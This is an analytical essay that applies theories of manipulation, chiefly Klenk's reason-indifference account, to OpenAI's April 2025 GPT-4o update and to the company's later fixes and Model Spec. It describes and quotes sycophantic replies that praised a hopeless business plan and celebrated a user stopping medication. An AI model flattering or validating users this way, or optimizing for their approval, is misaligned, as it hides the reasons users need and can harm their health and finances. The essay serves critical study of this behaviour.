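The most serious objection is that the account makes manipulation far too common. Someone who dresses smartly for a job interview wants the interviewer to think well of them, and probably hasn't considered whether a suit reveals any reason to do so. That would count as manipulation, and so would much of advertising. Klenk accepts this, but replies that "manipulative" should be a neutral description, so that an influence can be manipulative without being wrong.

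The reply is consistent, but people usually call something manipulative in order to criticize it, and under Klenk's definition the word no longer does that by itself. As the Stanford article points out, someone using a neutral definition still has to explain which manipulation is wrong. Showing that a chatbot was manipulative in Klenk's sense therefore doesn't by itself show that its behavior was wrong.

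Part of the missing explanation may be what people expect from each other. Patricia Greenspan, whom the article also discusses, suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the two people's relationship. Customers expect flattery from salesmen and discount it. Tarsney makes a similar point about advertising, which society can tolerate because people have learned to adjust for it. A customer who pays an independent interior designer for a frank opinion and gets the salesman's standard compliment has a much stronger complaint, because she relied on it as advice.

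A version of the same objection is more damaging when the influence comes from a machine. In the 2022 paper, Klenk remarks that most AI systems cannot grasp cause and effect, let alone the idea that one thing is a reason for another, and so may be unable in principle to aim at revealing reasons. If that inability were enough to meet condition (b), a chatbot that correctly explained why a tax return was due in January would be manipulating the user. Every chatbot would then count as manipulative, and the account would not distinguish the April update from any other. In 2024, Klenk listed the danger of classing generative AI too broadly as manipulative among the challenges he had not yet solved.

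The best solution is to interpret both conditions in terms of function. If a method's effect can explain why it is used, and so make it an attempt to influence people, then the same kind of explanation can show that a method exists to reveal reasons. Suppose a company trains a model on proofs and rewards only those in which every step follows. The model's proofs can have the function of showing readers why a theorem is true even if the model doesn't understand what a reason is. Klenk's 2024 wording allows this because it concerns what explains the choice of method, not what the influencer understands.

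The account also does not condemn warmth or emotion as such. Cass Sunstein thinks an action is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection, but Klenk answers that people often have good reasons for feelings and actions they haven't reflected on. A frightening photograph of a diseased lung can show a smoker a reason to stop. A soothing voice can show someone in a panic a reason to calm down, if the speaker uses it because the panic keeps that person from seeing that the situation is manageable.

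### Is a careless adviser only careless?

Another objection is that indifference is a much smaller fault than manipulation. A tired pharmacist who hands over the wrong leaflet has been negligent, but hardly anyone would call her a manipulator. Klenk invited this objection by first calling his view "careless influence". He later dropped the word "careless" because it suggested laziness, whereas manipulators often plan with great care. They are indifferent specifically to whether their method shows the other person any reasons.

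The pharmacist isn't indifferent in that sense. She hands out leaflets because they tell patients what they need to know, and if someone told her she had given out the wrong leaflet, she would replace it. If someone told the salesman that his praise was leading people to buy sofas that don't fit through their doors, he would change nothing unless sales fell or too many sofas came back.

The reply works for people, who can respond to a correction, but it is harder to use on an organization. In a company, one team may check that product information is accurate while another keeps whatever sells. Klenk's wording helps because he asks whether revealing reasons played a "decisive role" in the choice of method. The shop might have a strict rule against misstating prices and no rule about compliments, in which case its price labels would be reason-revealing and its praise would not. It makes more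 sense to apply the test to each kind of influence separately than to the whole shop.

### What the account leaves open

The account doesn't specify which reasons matter. The Stanford article raises this problem for every theory that ties manipulation to reasons, since reasons can be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, among others. Klenk also says that what it takes to reveal reasons needs more work. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions offer a workable answer, which is that the relevant reasons are those the person would count as bearing on the question if they had the facts and time to think. This borrows from Tarsney's test without making the verdict depend on how the choice turned out.

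Klenk's definition also doesn't show that the influence worked on anyone. He says explicitly that it covers manipulative action, not what it is to be manipulated. A salesman who flatters a customer has still acted manipulatively if the customer walks straight out. Showing that he changed anybody's mind would take separate evidence, such as a comparison with customers he didn't flatter.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. In his 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting people's weaknesses and working without their knowledge, and that cases resemble the clear examples to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether it is objectionable. Someone who rejects Klenk's definition can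 still use his conditions in this way, to describe what may be wrong with praise that takes no account of whether the person deserves it.

### Conditions to check

Evidence can help show whether the conditions are met, but some kinds are stronger than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the salesman praises 98 of 100 customers who have chosen well and 96 of 100 who have chosen badly. A difference that small is good evidence that nothing in his method depends on the reasons. An honest colleague might praise 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. But a large difference is weaker evidence that someone isn't manipulating, because in Trust Me the man's advice tracked the reasons perfectly for two months and he was manipulating all along. Judging manipulation therefore requires considering both the answers and what selected them.

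An influence that nobody intended is manipulative on the reason-indifference account if it meets these conditions:

1. Its effect on people explains why the influence exists. If the same words would have appeared whatever effect they had, the influence was an accident.
2. The effect is something particular that people do, think or feel. It is important to name it before going further, because a compliment may give a customer a fair reason to like the salesman and no reason at all to buy the sofa.
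3. Showing people the reasons that bear on that effect played no decisive part in selecting the method. The reasons are the ones they would recognize with the relevant facts and time to think.
4. Whoever or whatever selected the method would have kept it after learning that it hid those reasons, as long as it went on working. This separates indifference from an honest adviser's mistake.

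## Applying the indifference test to the April answers

Reading an answer closely is not enough to tell whether it meets the four conditions. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to a harmless conversation. He doubts that anyone can classify an influence reliably without looking at its motive or origin. Similarly, the chatbot said that a soggy cereal cafe "has potential", but a frank consultant could say the same of a cafe that did have potential.

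Klenk's initial idea is to work out what someone who wanted to reveal reasons would have said, and to treat a gap between that and the actual output as a sign of indifference. With a chat model, anyone can look for such a gap by changing the user's message in two ways and comparing the answers. If the merits of the case change while the user stays just as eager, an answer that tracks reasons should change too. If the merits stay the same but a flattering answer would earn more approval, the substance should stay the same. The tone can reasonably vary, since an anxious person may need a gentler version of the same verdict.

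A user's opinion can itself be evidence, which complicates the second change. According to *BASIL* (2025), which presents a method for measuring sycophancy with probability theory, a model that changes its answer after hearing the user's view may be updating rationally. As an invented example, suppose that one plan in ten is sound, and that 80 per cent of people with sound plans say they are certain of success, compared with 60 per cent of people with unsound ones. A user's certainty then raises the chance that their plan is sound from 10 per cent to about 13. A model that went from calling the plan weak to calling it brilliant would have changed its answer far more than that evidence justified. Changing whose plan it is makes a cleaner test than changing how certain the user is, because a plan is hardly more likely to work if it belongs to the user than if it belongs to a stranger.

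### Praise for a bad business idea

The exchange about a plan to sell excrement on a stick is the best documented from April. The model called the plan brilliant and, according to Futurism, wrote, "You're selling a feeling… and people are hungry for that right now." The second half of that sentence is a claim about demand, which would be a good reason to start the business if true, but the published parts of the reply contain nothing to support it. Because the reply looks like an argument, a reader may find it harder to dismiss than a plain compliment.

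To test whether a plan's merits affected the answer, someone could send the same cheerful message about a gift business that already had signed orders and known costs. Nobody has published such a comparison for the April update. In the closest experiment, Shumer gave an unknown version of GPT-4o worse and worse ideas, and it eventually turned one down. So the model probably responded to the quality of a plan but had a very low standard for approving one.

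Changing the expected approval would probably have had a larger effect. Goedecke's advice to pretend that your work is someone else's is an informal version of this test, and Sharma and colleagues found that assistants' feedback depended on whether the user liked the text. Sentinel Colorado, a local newspaper, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a chatbot is less sycophantic if it first turns the user's statement into a question. The newspaper also quotes Daniel Khashabi of Johns Hopkins University, whose group studied how people frame their conversations, as saying that "the more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is". None of this work tested the April update, so it supports only a prediction about the update.

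*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user whether or not the claim is correct. A reply could call the user an original thinker and then explain that the plan would lose money. That would be silly, but the user would still have the reasons they needed. The April reply praised the user and also endorsed the plan, and the endorsement hid those reasons.

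Conditions 1 and 3 concern why the praise was there. OpenAI added a training signal that rewarded clicks and released the version that trial users liked best, so people's reactions are a good explanation for the extra praise. Nothing suggests that anyone selected the praise because it helped users see whether their plans were sound. This answer very probably meets both conditions, and would have even if the plan had been excellent. For the same reason, the furniture salesman manipulates even the customer whose sofa suits her.

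### Approval of stopping medication

"I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey" contains no claim about the world, so a fact-check would find no error. The reasons that bear on the user's decision include which medicine it was, why a doctor had prescribed it and whether the doctor knew the user had stopped. Someone who had given up hay fever tablets and someone who had given up lithium, which doctors prescribe to stabilize mood, could both write that they had stopped their meds and be equally proud of it. Anyone trying to show them reasons would have to ask which medicine they meant, and the published part of the reply contains no such question.

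Comparing this answer with the reply to the example prompt about radio signals comes close to a real test of whether the model responded to the merits. That prompt gave much stronger reasons for alarm, but the model still congratulated the user for "taking control of your own life", according to a comment piece in the Taipei Times (2025). The comparison is weak because it rests on one reply to each message, and the second reply may date from after OpenAI's first fix.

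A user could change the expected approval by writing that their brother had stopped his medication. The medical facts would be the same, but a worried sibling would be less likely to reward a reply that celebrated the decision. Having the user regret stopping would be a poorer test, because regret may be a sign that something has gone wrong. Nobody appears to have published either version for the April update.

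The verdict here is less firm than for the business plan. OpenAI tested its models' answers on health and suicide before release, so some of its work probably made the model more cautious. The model may have responded to medical reasons when a user spelled them out but missed them in a vague message about a spiritual awakening, which would be closer to an honest adviser's mistake. But the radio signals were more than a vague hint. The reply was probably manipulative, though a few reruns on the withdrawn model could overturn that verdict.

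### Encouraging anger or a rash act

No published exchange shows the April update encouraging someone's anger. The Taipei Times piece says the chatbot cheered people on even as they expressed hatred for others, but the reply it quotes is the one about radio signals. The following case is invented.

Nadia finds out that a colleague presented her analysis to the directors as his own. She tells ChatGPT that she is furious and is about to email her resignation to the whole company. It replies that her anger is completely justified, that people like him never change, and that she should send the email tonight.

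Her anger may well be justified, and a reply that said so could be showing her a reason. The advice to send the email is the problem. To test whether that advice depends on the merits of her complaint, suppose the colleague's slides credited her on a page she hadn't seen. She would be just as angry, so a reply based on her approval would stay the same, whereas one based on reasons would at least include a question about what the slides said.

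We can test the model's approval by having the colleague describe the same events to it and complain that Nadia is about to make a scene. If the model backs him as warmly as it backed her, its answer depends on who is asking. The two replies cannot both be sound judgments of the same quarrel, and we can see that without an expert deciding who was right. Anyone can run this test on a current chatbot.

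The evidence that April's replies would have failed the test is indirect. OpenAI admitted that the update fuelled anger, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies tend to leave out the other person's side. Neither piece of evidence ties the behaviour to training on approval. The real replies were manipulative if they resembled the one to Nadia and if training on approval produced them, but neither condition has been shown to hold.

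### Approval, belief and action

Condition 2 requires a particular effect, which makes the April update harder to judge than the salesman, who wants to sell a sofa. The thumbs signal recorded clicks, and the A/B test recorded clicks, preferences and return visits. Neither recorded whether a user came to believe that a plan was good, or spent $30,000 on it. If selection responded only to approval, it is hard to see how the update could have been aimed at any other effect.

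Some critics would say that the answers were meant to win users' approval. The anthropologist Webb Keane, quoted by TIME, calls AI flattery "a strategy to produce this addictive behavior" and compares it to infinite scrolling. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user wrote that the flattery was manipulation and most likely strategic, since people who feel validated stay longer and eventually pay. No one has produced evidence of such a strategy at OpenAI. But Klenk's account doesn't require one, because the update's success at bringing people back each day helped it win the A/B test.

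It is less obvious that flattery hides the reasons for approving of an answer, since enjoying a reply can be a good reason to click thumbs-up. A joke, for example, can be funny whatever the reader believes. But a compliment loses its appeal once people learn that everybody gets the same one, as users did when they compared screenshots. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* quotes an X user whose non-technical sister was finding the model hard to trust because it kept validating her. Had such users known the relevant facts, they would not have counted the praise as a reason to approve. The update therefore manipulated users into approving, and to a lesser extent into returning.

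To test whether an effect of the flattering answers helped them score well, we can imagine the answers without it. If no user had believed the praise at all, fewer would have clicked thumbs-up, so believing it, at least a little, helped the answers score well. But if users had believed the praise and never spent money on their plans, the clicks would have been the same, because people usually click soon after reading an answer.

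On this reasoning, the update manipulated users into approving and, as a means to that, into thinking better of themselves and their ideas than they had reason to. Spending money, not taking medicine and sending emails were side effects, so the update did not manipulate users into acting on their ideas, although it put them at risk by making them surer.

Return visits are a possible exception. A person who falls out with their family on the model's advice might spend more evenings talking to ChatGPT, and an A/B test that measured daily visits would have counted those extra visits in the update's favour. There is no evidence that this happened often enough to matter.

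An earlier paper, *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), reaches a similar result by a different route. It argues that an AI system that uses language can behave manipulatively without intending to manipulate anyone. The paper covers behaviour that the system's training objective encourages and excludes behaviour that happens by error. Developers often know the objective, so they can check whether what the person did benefited the system. A user's click benefited the model because it raised the score, but a user's investment in a joke gift did not benefit it. Outsiders can apply this check to the April update only roughly, because OpenAI has not published the full objective.

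### Did the model only repeat what users already thought?

The user who had stopped taking medication made that decision before writing to ChatGPT, and Nadia was already angry when she opened it. One could say that the model merely reflected what they already thought and felt. Germani and Spitale (2026) come close to this view of the GPT-4o episode in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*. They argue that the model was "complacent", meaning that it went along with the user's framing because that was the simplest way to satisfy its training objective, and that only someone with motives can be a sycophant.

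Complacency describes the medication reply well. It doesn't describe the IQ estimate or the claim that people were hungry for a novelty gift, because the users hadn't said either of those things. Germani and Spitale don't think complacency is harmless, and they call such models "active accelerants" of biased reasoning. A model can also add to what a user says. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which studied people who had fallen into delusions, 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. The chatbots commonly rephrased a remark, extended it, and then called the result unique or important. Those participants are not typical users, and the figure does not describe the April update.

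Even an exact echo can influence someone who takes it for a second opinion. Suppose again that one plan in ten is sound, and that a user assumes ChatGPT approves of sound plans twice as often as unsound ones. Each approval then doubles the user's odds that a plan is sound, so their estimate rises from 10 per cent to 18 after one approval, 47 after three and 78 after five. If the model approves of everything, its approvals are no evidence, and the estimate should have stayed at 10 per cent.

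A careful user would realize that five approvals from one model in one conversation are not five separate opinions, but that may not be enough protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from modelling and simulation that people can become confident in outlandish beliefs even if they weigh evidence perfectly. The users in the study were simulated, but the result means we can't assume that only gullible people are at risk.

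The objection is still right that an approving reply can change less once a user has already acted. Nobody knows whether the person who stopped taking medication would otherwise have gone back to it.

### Was the flattery too obvious to manipulate anyone?

The update could be manipulative even though people were joking about it within two days, because manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Janice saw through her father's guilt trip and gave in anyway. In a case Klenk borrows from Gorin, Adams openly tempts Wilson, a recovering alcoholic and his rival for a promotion, until she starts drinking again and her work suffers.

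Some chatbot users describe the same thing in the discussions of sycophancy collected in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026). Some who noticed the sycophancy stopped talking to chatbots about anything emotional and used them only for practical tasks. Another user, who called the flattery manipulation, added, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

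It is unknown how many of April's users saw through the praise. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed the field's tests and found that none explicitly measured how people perceive sycophantic answers. The A/B test suggests that many users did not mind the praise, which could mean that they missed it or enjoyed it anyway.

The objection largely succeeds for people who were baiting the model for a laugh. The model used the same method on them, but it probably didn't change their opinions. Klenk's definition covers the attempt, so the answers were still manipulative, just as a salesman's flattery is when the customer leaves without buying.

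### Did approval follow good reasons after all?

OpenAI makes a fair point that a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer. If so, the thumbs signal carried some information about reasons, and calling it indifferent seems exaggerated.

Clicks reflect the faults that a user can already see, however, while people mostly ask for advice about the ones they can't. A user who gets the wrong oven temperature from ChatGPT knows that evening, but a user whose business plan it wrongly endorses may find out a year later, long after clicking thumbs-up. The politician in Gorin's example also uses sound arguments when they win votes, so the test depends on cases where approval and good reasons favor different answers. In those cases, a signal built from clicks follows approval.

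The writer Mike Caulfield offers a more interesting defence in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*. He argues that no developer can make a model correct every mistaken user, because the model isn't always right. This exposes a real flaw in any test that simply counts agreement, since a model that defers to a plumber about plumbing is probably being sensible. But deferring for that reason is itself a response to evidence, and it should stop when the user plainly has no special knowledge. No user's special knowledge could justify a chatbot in estimating an IQ of 130 from a few misspelled lines.

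Another defence is that, according to OpenAI, the primary reward signal held sycophancy in check, and its reward signals as a whole were meant to cover correctness. Some critics would give this little weight. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human feedback creates "structural indifference", a reward that never pushes the model towards the truth. That claim is too strong, because Sharma and colleagues found that people's choices favoured truthful answers to some degree.

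But the flattery may still count as manipulative even though training rewarded correctness. In the invented scores used earlier to explain the postmortem, the primary reward signal was always higher for the candid answer, so it cannot explain the flattery. By Klenk's test, revealing reasons played no decisive role in the flattery.

Testing each feature separately also avoids applying the verdict to everything ChatGPT wrote that weekend. If OpenAI had set the weight of the thumbs signal to zero, correct answers to factual questions would have remained and much of the extra flattery would presumably have gone. The verdict on the flattery already in the March version depends on where it came from. If it came from users' choices between pairs of answers, it also existed because people approved of it. If the model had copied it from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, its effect on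 people may not explain it, and condition 1 would fail. The verdict of manipulation is therefore firmest for the increase in flattery in April.

### Was it a defect and nobody's act?

Willison called the problem "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's postmortem to a good report on a service outage. If it was only a bug, manipulation seems the wrong word, since Klenk restricts the discussion to non-accidental influence in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on Cardiff University's blog.

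Whether a bug counts as an accident in this sense depends on what produced it. If a corrupted file had made ChatGPT print compliments at random, their effect on readers would not have explained why they appeared. In April the scoring system apparently worked as designed, and compliments became more common because people responded to them. Their influence was therefore not an accident, even though the result was unwanted.

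Klenk's 2024 paper discusses a close parallel in some web design tools, which run A/B tests and automatically install the winning design. A site owner who wants only an effective page can end up with one that tricks visitors, and Klenk argues that the owner may be said to act manipulatively because they were indifferent to how the page worked. OpenAI took more care than this owner, since it ran safety evaluations first, but it also had less excuse, because people made the final choice after testers had told them that something was off.

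Someone made that choice, whatever one says about the training. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophy article on harm from chatbot relationships, argues that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, even though they cannot control every output, because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use their products. OpenAI took a similar position in its postmortem, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

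### What the rival tests would say

The other definitions of manipulation give different verdicts on the same answers. In the table, "anger" refers to the invented reply to Nadia.

| Test | Business plan | Medication | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle (1996) | No | No | No |
| *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* | Only if the user missed the flattery | Probably, if the user was sincere | Probably |
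| Gorin | Only if OpenAI's indifference was deliberate | Only if OpenAI's indifference was deliberate | Only if OpenAI's indifference was deliberate |
| Klenk (2024) | Yes | Probably | Only if approval produced the reply |
| Tarsney | Only if it led to a choice the user would reject on reflection | Only if it kept the user off medicine they would want on reflection | Yes, if she sent the email and would not have on reflection |

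Under Noggle's test, the update was not manipulative in any of the cases, because nobody is known to have wanted users to hold beliefs that OpenAI's staff considered false. Carroll and colleagues' definition, which also requires covertness, would give roughly the same results as the hidden-influence test.

The tests also depend on different facts, some easier to get than others. Tarsney's depends on what particular users did and what they would have chosen after a week's thought. Gorin's depends on what OpenAI's staff had in mind when they approved the launch. Klenk's depends mainly on how OpenAI weighted its training and why it picked this version, which the company's records should show. An investigator with a subpoena, or OpenAI itself, could establish most of those facts.

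### What was indifferent to reasons?

So far "indifferent" has described an answer, a model, a training process and a company, and it matters which of them it fits. An individual answer is the least plausible candidate, because the same words can be honest or manipulative depending on how they came about. A filter that removed words like "brilliant" and "genius" would remove some deserved praise and miss quieter flattery.

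A model can be indifferent in the limited sense that its answers don't vary with the reasons. This doesn't require an inner life, and researchers can measure it. Germani and Spitale suggest checking how much a model's answers shift when the user's framing changes slightly, and how often it corrects a false premise without being asked. But they warn that calling the model a flatterer encourages people to teach it better manners instead of changing its rewards. They are right about this, although their summary of the episode blames human raters, while OpenAI blamed clicks from users. The difference matters because a company can ask raters to check facts, but can't ask that of a user who has just shared a poem.

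If the indifference was in the training process, its most obvious source is the thumbs signal, where a thumbs-up for a pleasant answer counted as much as one for a good answer. A new model trained with the same signal at the same weight would probably behave similarly.

The company is the only candidate that can understand reasons, and so the only one that anybody can blame. *Machine Bullshit* mentions a similar definition by Bergstrom, who judges a language model's bullshit by its designers' intent because he thinks AI has no beliefs. Klenk is more cautious about intent. He cites Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said Facebook's guiding question had been how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. Even there, Klenk calls the link between Facebook's intention and its influence on any one person tenuous.

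The candidates for selector differ on condition 4, whether the selector would have kept the method after learning that it hid reasons. The training process would have kept it, because it responded only to scores. OpenAI's staff are harder to judge. Those who approved the launch did so despite the Model Behavior team's warning. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

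OpenAI withdrew a version that had won the company's own trial. A wholly indifferent company would have done this only if the mockery had become too damaging, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the mockery influenced the decision. The company went back to the March version, although that was sycophantic too.

The best description is that many people at OpenAI cared whether ChatGPT gave users good reasons, but that concern counted for too little when the company used thumbs ratings to select answers and trial results to decide which version to launch. The indifference lay in those two selection methods, and the company was responsible for both. Withdrawing the April update removed one result of these methods but did not by itself change them.

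## Judging what OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery within about a day by restoring the March version. To deal with the cause, it also had to change the training reward and the way it chose which candidate to release, since both had favored flattery. In its first post, OpenAI mostly promised to change how ChatGPT learns from feedback and how much users can adjust it. In the postmortem three days later, it mostly promised to change how it approves releases.

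| Commitment | Post | What it acts on | Does it rely on users' approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction | First post | Reward | Yes |
| Refine training and system prompts to steer away from sycophancy | First post | Reward and instructions | Not necessarily |
| Let users choose a personality and give real-time feedback | First post | User choice | Yes |
| Bring broader public input into default behaviour | First post | Model Spec | Partly |
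| Let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good | Postmortem | Release gate | No |
| Run sycophancy evaluations before deployment | Postmortem | Release gate | No |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Postmortem | Release gate | No |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test with volunteers, in some cases | Postmortem | Release gate | Partly |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Postmortem | Release gate | Only the A/B tests |
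| Announce small updates and their known limitations | Postmortem | Disclosure | No |

OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using the thumbs signal. In the postmortem it defended the signal as "often useful".

### Promises with a public record

OpenAI has visibly acted on two of its promises. In its first post, it spoke of bringing "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behaviour, and *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. A survey can ask people how a model should treat somebody else, so they aren't rating praise of their own work. But the survey influences the text of the Spec, and a model's behaviour changes only if OpenAI follows that text in training or testing.

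OpenAI also promised to better measure how closely its models follow the Spec. It has published a comparison on its alignment blog, where the later GPT-5 models score in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. In earlier generations, models that reason before answering complied distinctly more than those that don't, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI cautions that some improvement was expected, because the Spec has changed since it trained the older models.

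An overall score is a weak guide to how well a model follows any single rule. If two test questions in every hundred concerned sycophancy, a model that failed both would lose only two points. After the postmortem, Adler said he hoped OpenAI would now have an evaluation for every goal in the Spec. OpenAI could show that it does by reporting a score for each rule.

For the remaining promises, the two posts show only what OpenAI intended in the spring of 2025. Outsiders can check some of these promises in system cards, the reports in which OpenAI describes its safety testing for big launches. The April update was a more routine change, which OpenAI calls a mainline update. A sycophancy score in a major new model's system card would show that the test exists, but not that OpenAI runs it before a small update like April's. Release notes are a better place to check that, since OpenAI promised to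 list known limitations there too.

The promise to block bad launches is even harder to verify. If OpenAI stops a version because testers found it sycophantic, the public will probably never hear of it.

### The release gate

OpenAI said that behaviour problems, such as those involving hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, could now stop a launch. It committed to acting on rough measurements or testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In April it had launched the update despite testers' concerns, when the A/B tests looked good.

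A block of this kind can make a release depend on whether the model shows people the relevant reasons, which relying on users' reactions does not. For example, OpenAI might stop a launch because a tester found the model equally enthusiastic about a hopeless business plan and a sound one, even if trial users enjoyed its answers. Of all the promises, this one comes closest to removing indifference to reasons at the release stage.

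The promise still leaves a lot to the people making the decision. OpenAI said it would explicitly approve model behaviour by "weighing both quantitative and qualitative signals", but it weighed both in April too. It did not say how serious a tester's objection has to be to stop a release. It could have given testers a veto, though that might stop releases over matters of taste. A milder rule would require anyone who wants to overrule the testers to first find out what is bothering them. In April, this would have meant asking why the model felt "slightly off", and the Model Behavior team apparently already had an answer.

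The timing of hands-on testing may matter as much as the weight OpenAI gives it. OpenAI wrote that it should value this testing more before making a model available to "any of our users", which would include users in an A/B test. If testers report before the A/B test begins, OpenAI will have no favorable results from it to weigh against their doubts.

Even a strict gate acts only on models that OpenAI has already trained. Suppose, with invented figures, that five candidates endorse a hopeless plan 8, 12, 17, 19 and 31 times in 100, and that OpenAI rejects any that do so more than 20 times. The gate removes the worst candidate, but if trial users prefer the more flattering of the other four, the A/B test then picks the one that scored 19. The gate limits how much the chosen model flatters, but selection by user approval still favours the most flattering model within that limit.

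OpenAI could avoid this by penalizing measured sycophancy during training, which would act on the cause directly. Its promise to refine "core training techniques" leaves room for that. It would then need a separate test to decide on release, because a model trained against one set of questions can learn to do well on them and still flatter people elsewhere. Williams and colleagues' harmful models often passed the standard sycophancy tests without being trained to.

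In the alpha phase, volunteers know they are testing a model and can explain what is wrong with it, which a thumbs-up doesn't show. Chen's account of April suggests that a small group of heavy users noticed the flattery first, and people like them are the most likely to volunteer. But the people most at risk from flattery are probably the least likely to report it, and someone who believes the praise will give a glowing review. An alpha test also releases the model to real people, so OpenAI would need to run its safety checks first and not rely on volunteers for them.

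### Disclosure and user choice

Announcing an update helps users understand why ChatGPT has started talking to them differently. It would also have helped researchers match April screenshots to versions. Whether an announcement weakens the charge of manipulation depends on how manipulation is defined. On the hidden-influence view, a clear warning that the new version tends to overpraise might be enough to end the manipulation, because users could then easily become aware of it. Klenk's view depends on why ChatGPT gives the praise, which a warning doesn't change. Release notes would better protect the people who read them, but someone telling ChatGPT about their spiritual awakening is unlikely to have done so.

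OpenAI argues for more user control because a single default personality can't suit 500 million people a week across every culture. That is plainly true of tone. Some people want brisk answers and others want gentle ones, and they are the best judges of which they prefer. A user who deliberately asks for constant encouragement also knows that the model is encouraging because they asked it to be.

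Real-time feedback needs more care, because it lets a user's approval shape the model's replies during a conversation. If a user reacts well to praise and the model responds with more, the user is flattered without having decided to ask for it. A personality menu at least makes people choose once, before the model has commented on their work.

Under the Model Spec, neither kind of control should turn off honest judgement. The Spec gives each rule a level of authority. A model may set aside a "guideline" if the context suggests the user would prefer that, but only an explicit instruction can override a "user" level rule, such as the one against sycophancy. In the 27 October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also commits to never letting personalization in ChatGPT override anything above a guideline. Someone who picks a warm personality should therefore get a kinder tone but the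 same verdict on their business plan.

### The Model Spec's rule on sycophancy

OpenAI already had this rule when it released the update. The 11 April edition, dated less than two weeks before the rollout, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", in which OpenAI (2025) instructs the model to be useful to people without flattering them or always taking their side.

In one example from that section, a user asks about a short definition of the electoral college and remarks that it seems "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects as sycophantic a reply that calls the definition great and in need of no changes, even though that reply contradicts the user. It also rejects a reply that agrees the definition is lacking but doesn't name anything missing. Only the approved reply gives the user something to judge the definition by. It calls the definition accurate and short, then lists what a fuller one could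 cover, such as the winner-takes-all system in most states.

Another example sets a lower bar. A user shares a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room, but the poem doesn't follow the five-seven-five syllable pattern. The approved reply praises the poem at length, suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions the syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects a reply with similar praise because it omits the pattern. By this standard, a model may praise lavishly if it also mentions the main fault. Some of April's gushing replies might have passed, but the published part of the reply about the joke gift business would not, since it mentions no faults.

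A neighbouring guideline would have covered the more dangerous answers. Under it, the model should point out, briefly and respectfully, when a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, and then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a person asks whether it is bad that they use fentanyl twice a week. The approved reply explains the risk of overdose and suggests talking to a healthcare provider, without lecturing. The April model, by contrast, told a user who had stopped their medication that it was proud of them.

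So OpenAI had adequate rules in April 2025 but no release test to enforce the one on sycophancy, and later changes to the wording matter less than they might seem to. The October 2025 edition keeps the sycophancy rule word for word. OpenAI added an introduction to the surrounding section on honesty, which describes the assistant as "not afraid to respectfully disagree with the user or challenge their thinking". It also expanded the rule against lying, so that unless explicitly told to, a model must never covertly pursue goals that materially influence its answers without disclosure and consent.

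OpenAI made larger changes on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new edition groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), compares it with the previous text and quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users in the cases they did not foresee. OpenAI presents this as a fault in a model, but in April 2025 its own training and trials were optimizing for immediate approval.

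According to the passage, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately, which is close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. OpenAI's example, a user who might regret sending an angry email, is much like Nadia's case. The model should raise the point and help the user reflect, without treating its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

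Mowshowitz finds the new edition similar in substance to the old one. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do when the rules conflict. That criticism seems to apply to the angry email, because almost anyone would suggest waiting until morning. A harder example would be someone who has spent ten years on a dull novel, has already booked the launch party and asks what ChatGPT thinks of the book.

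The new edition also addresses the memory problem OpenAI mentioned in its postmortem. According to Clubic's report *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who describe themselves as committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court ruling unless they explicitly ask for a partisan reading. If models follow it, the rule would counter the effect Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, in which a user profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement.

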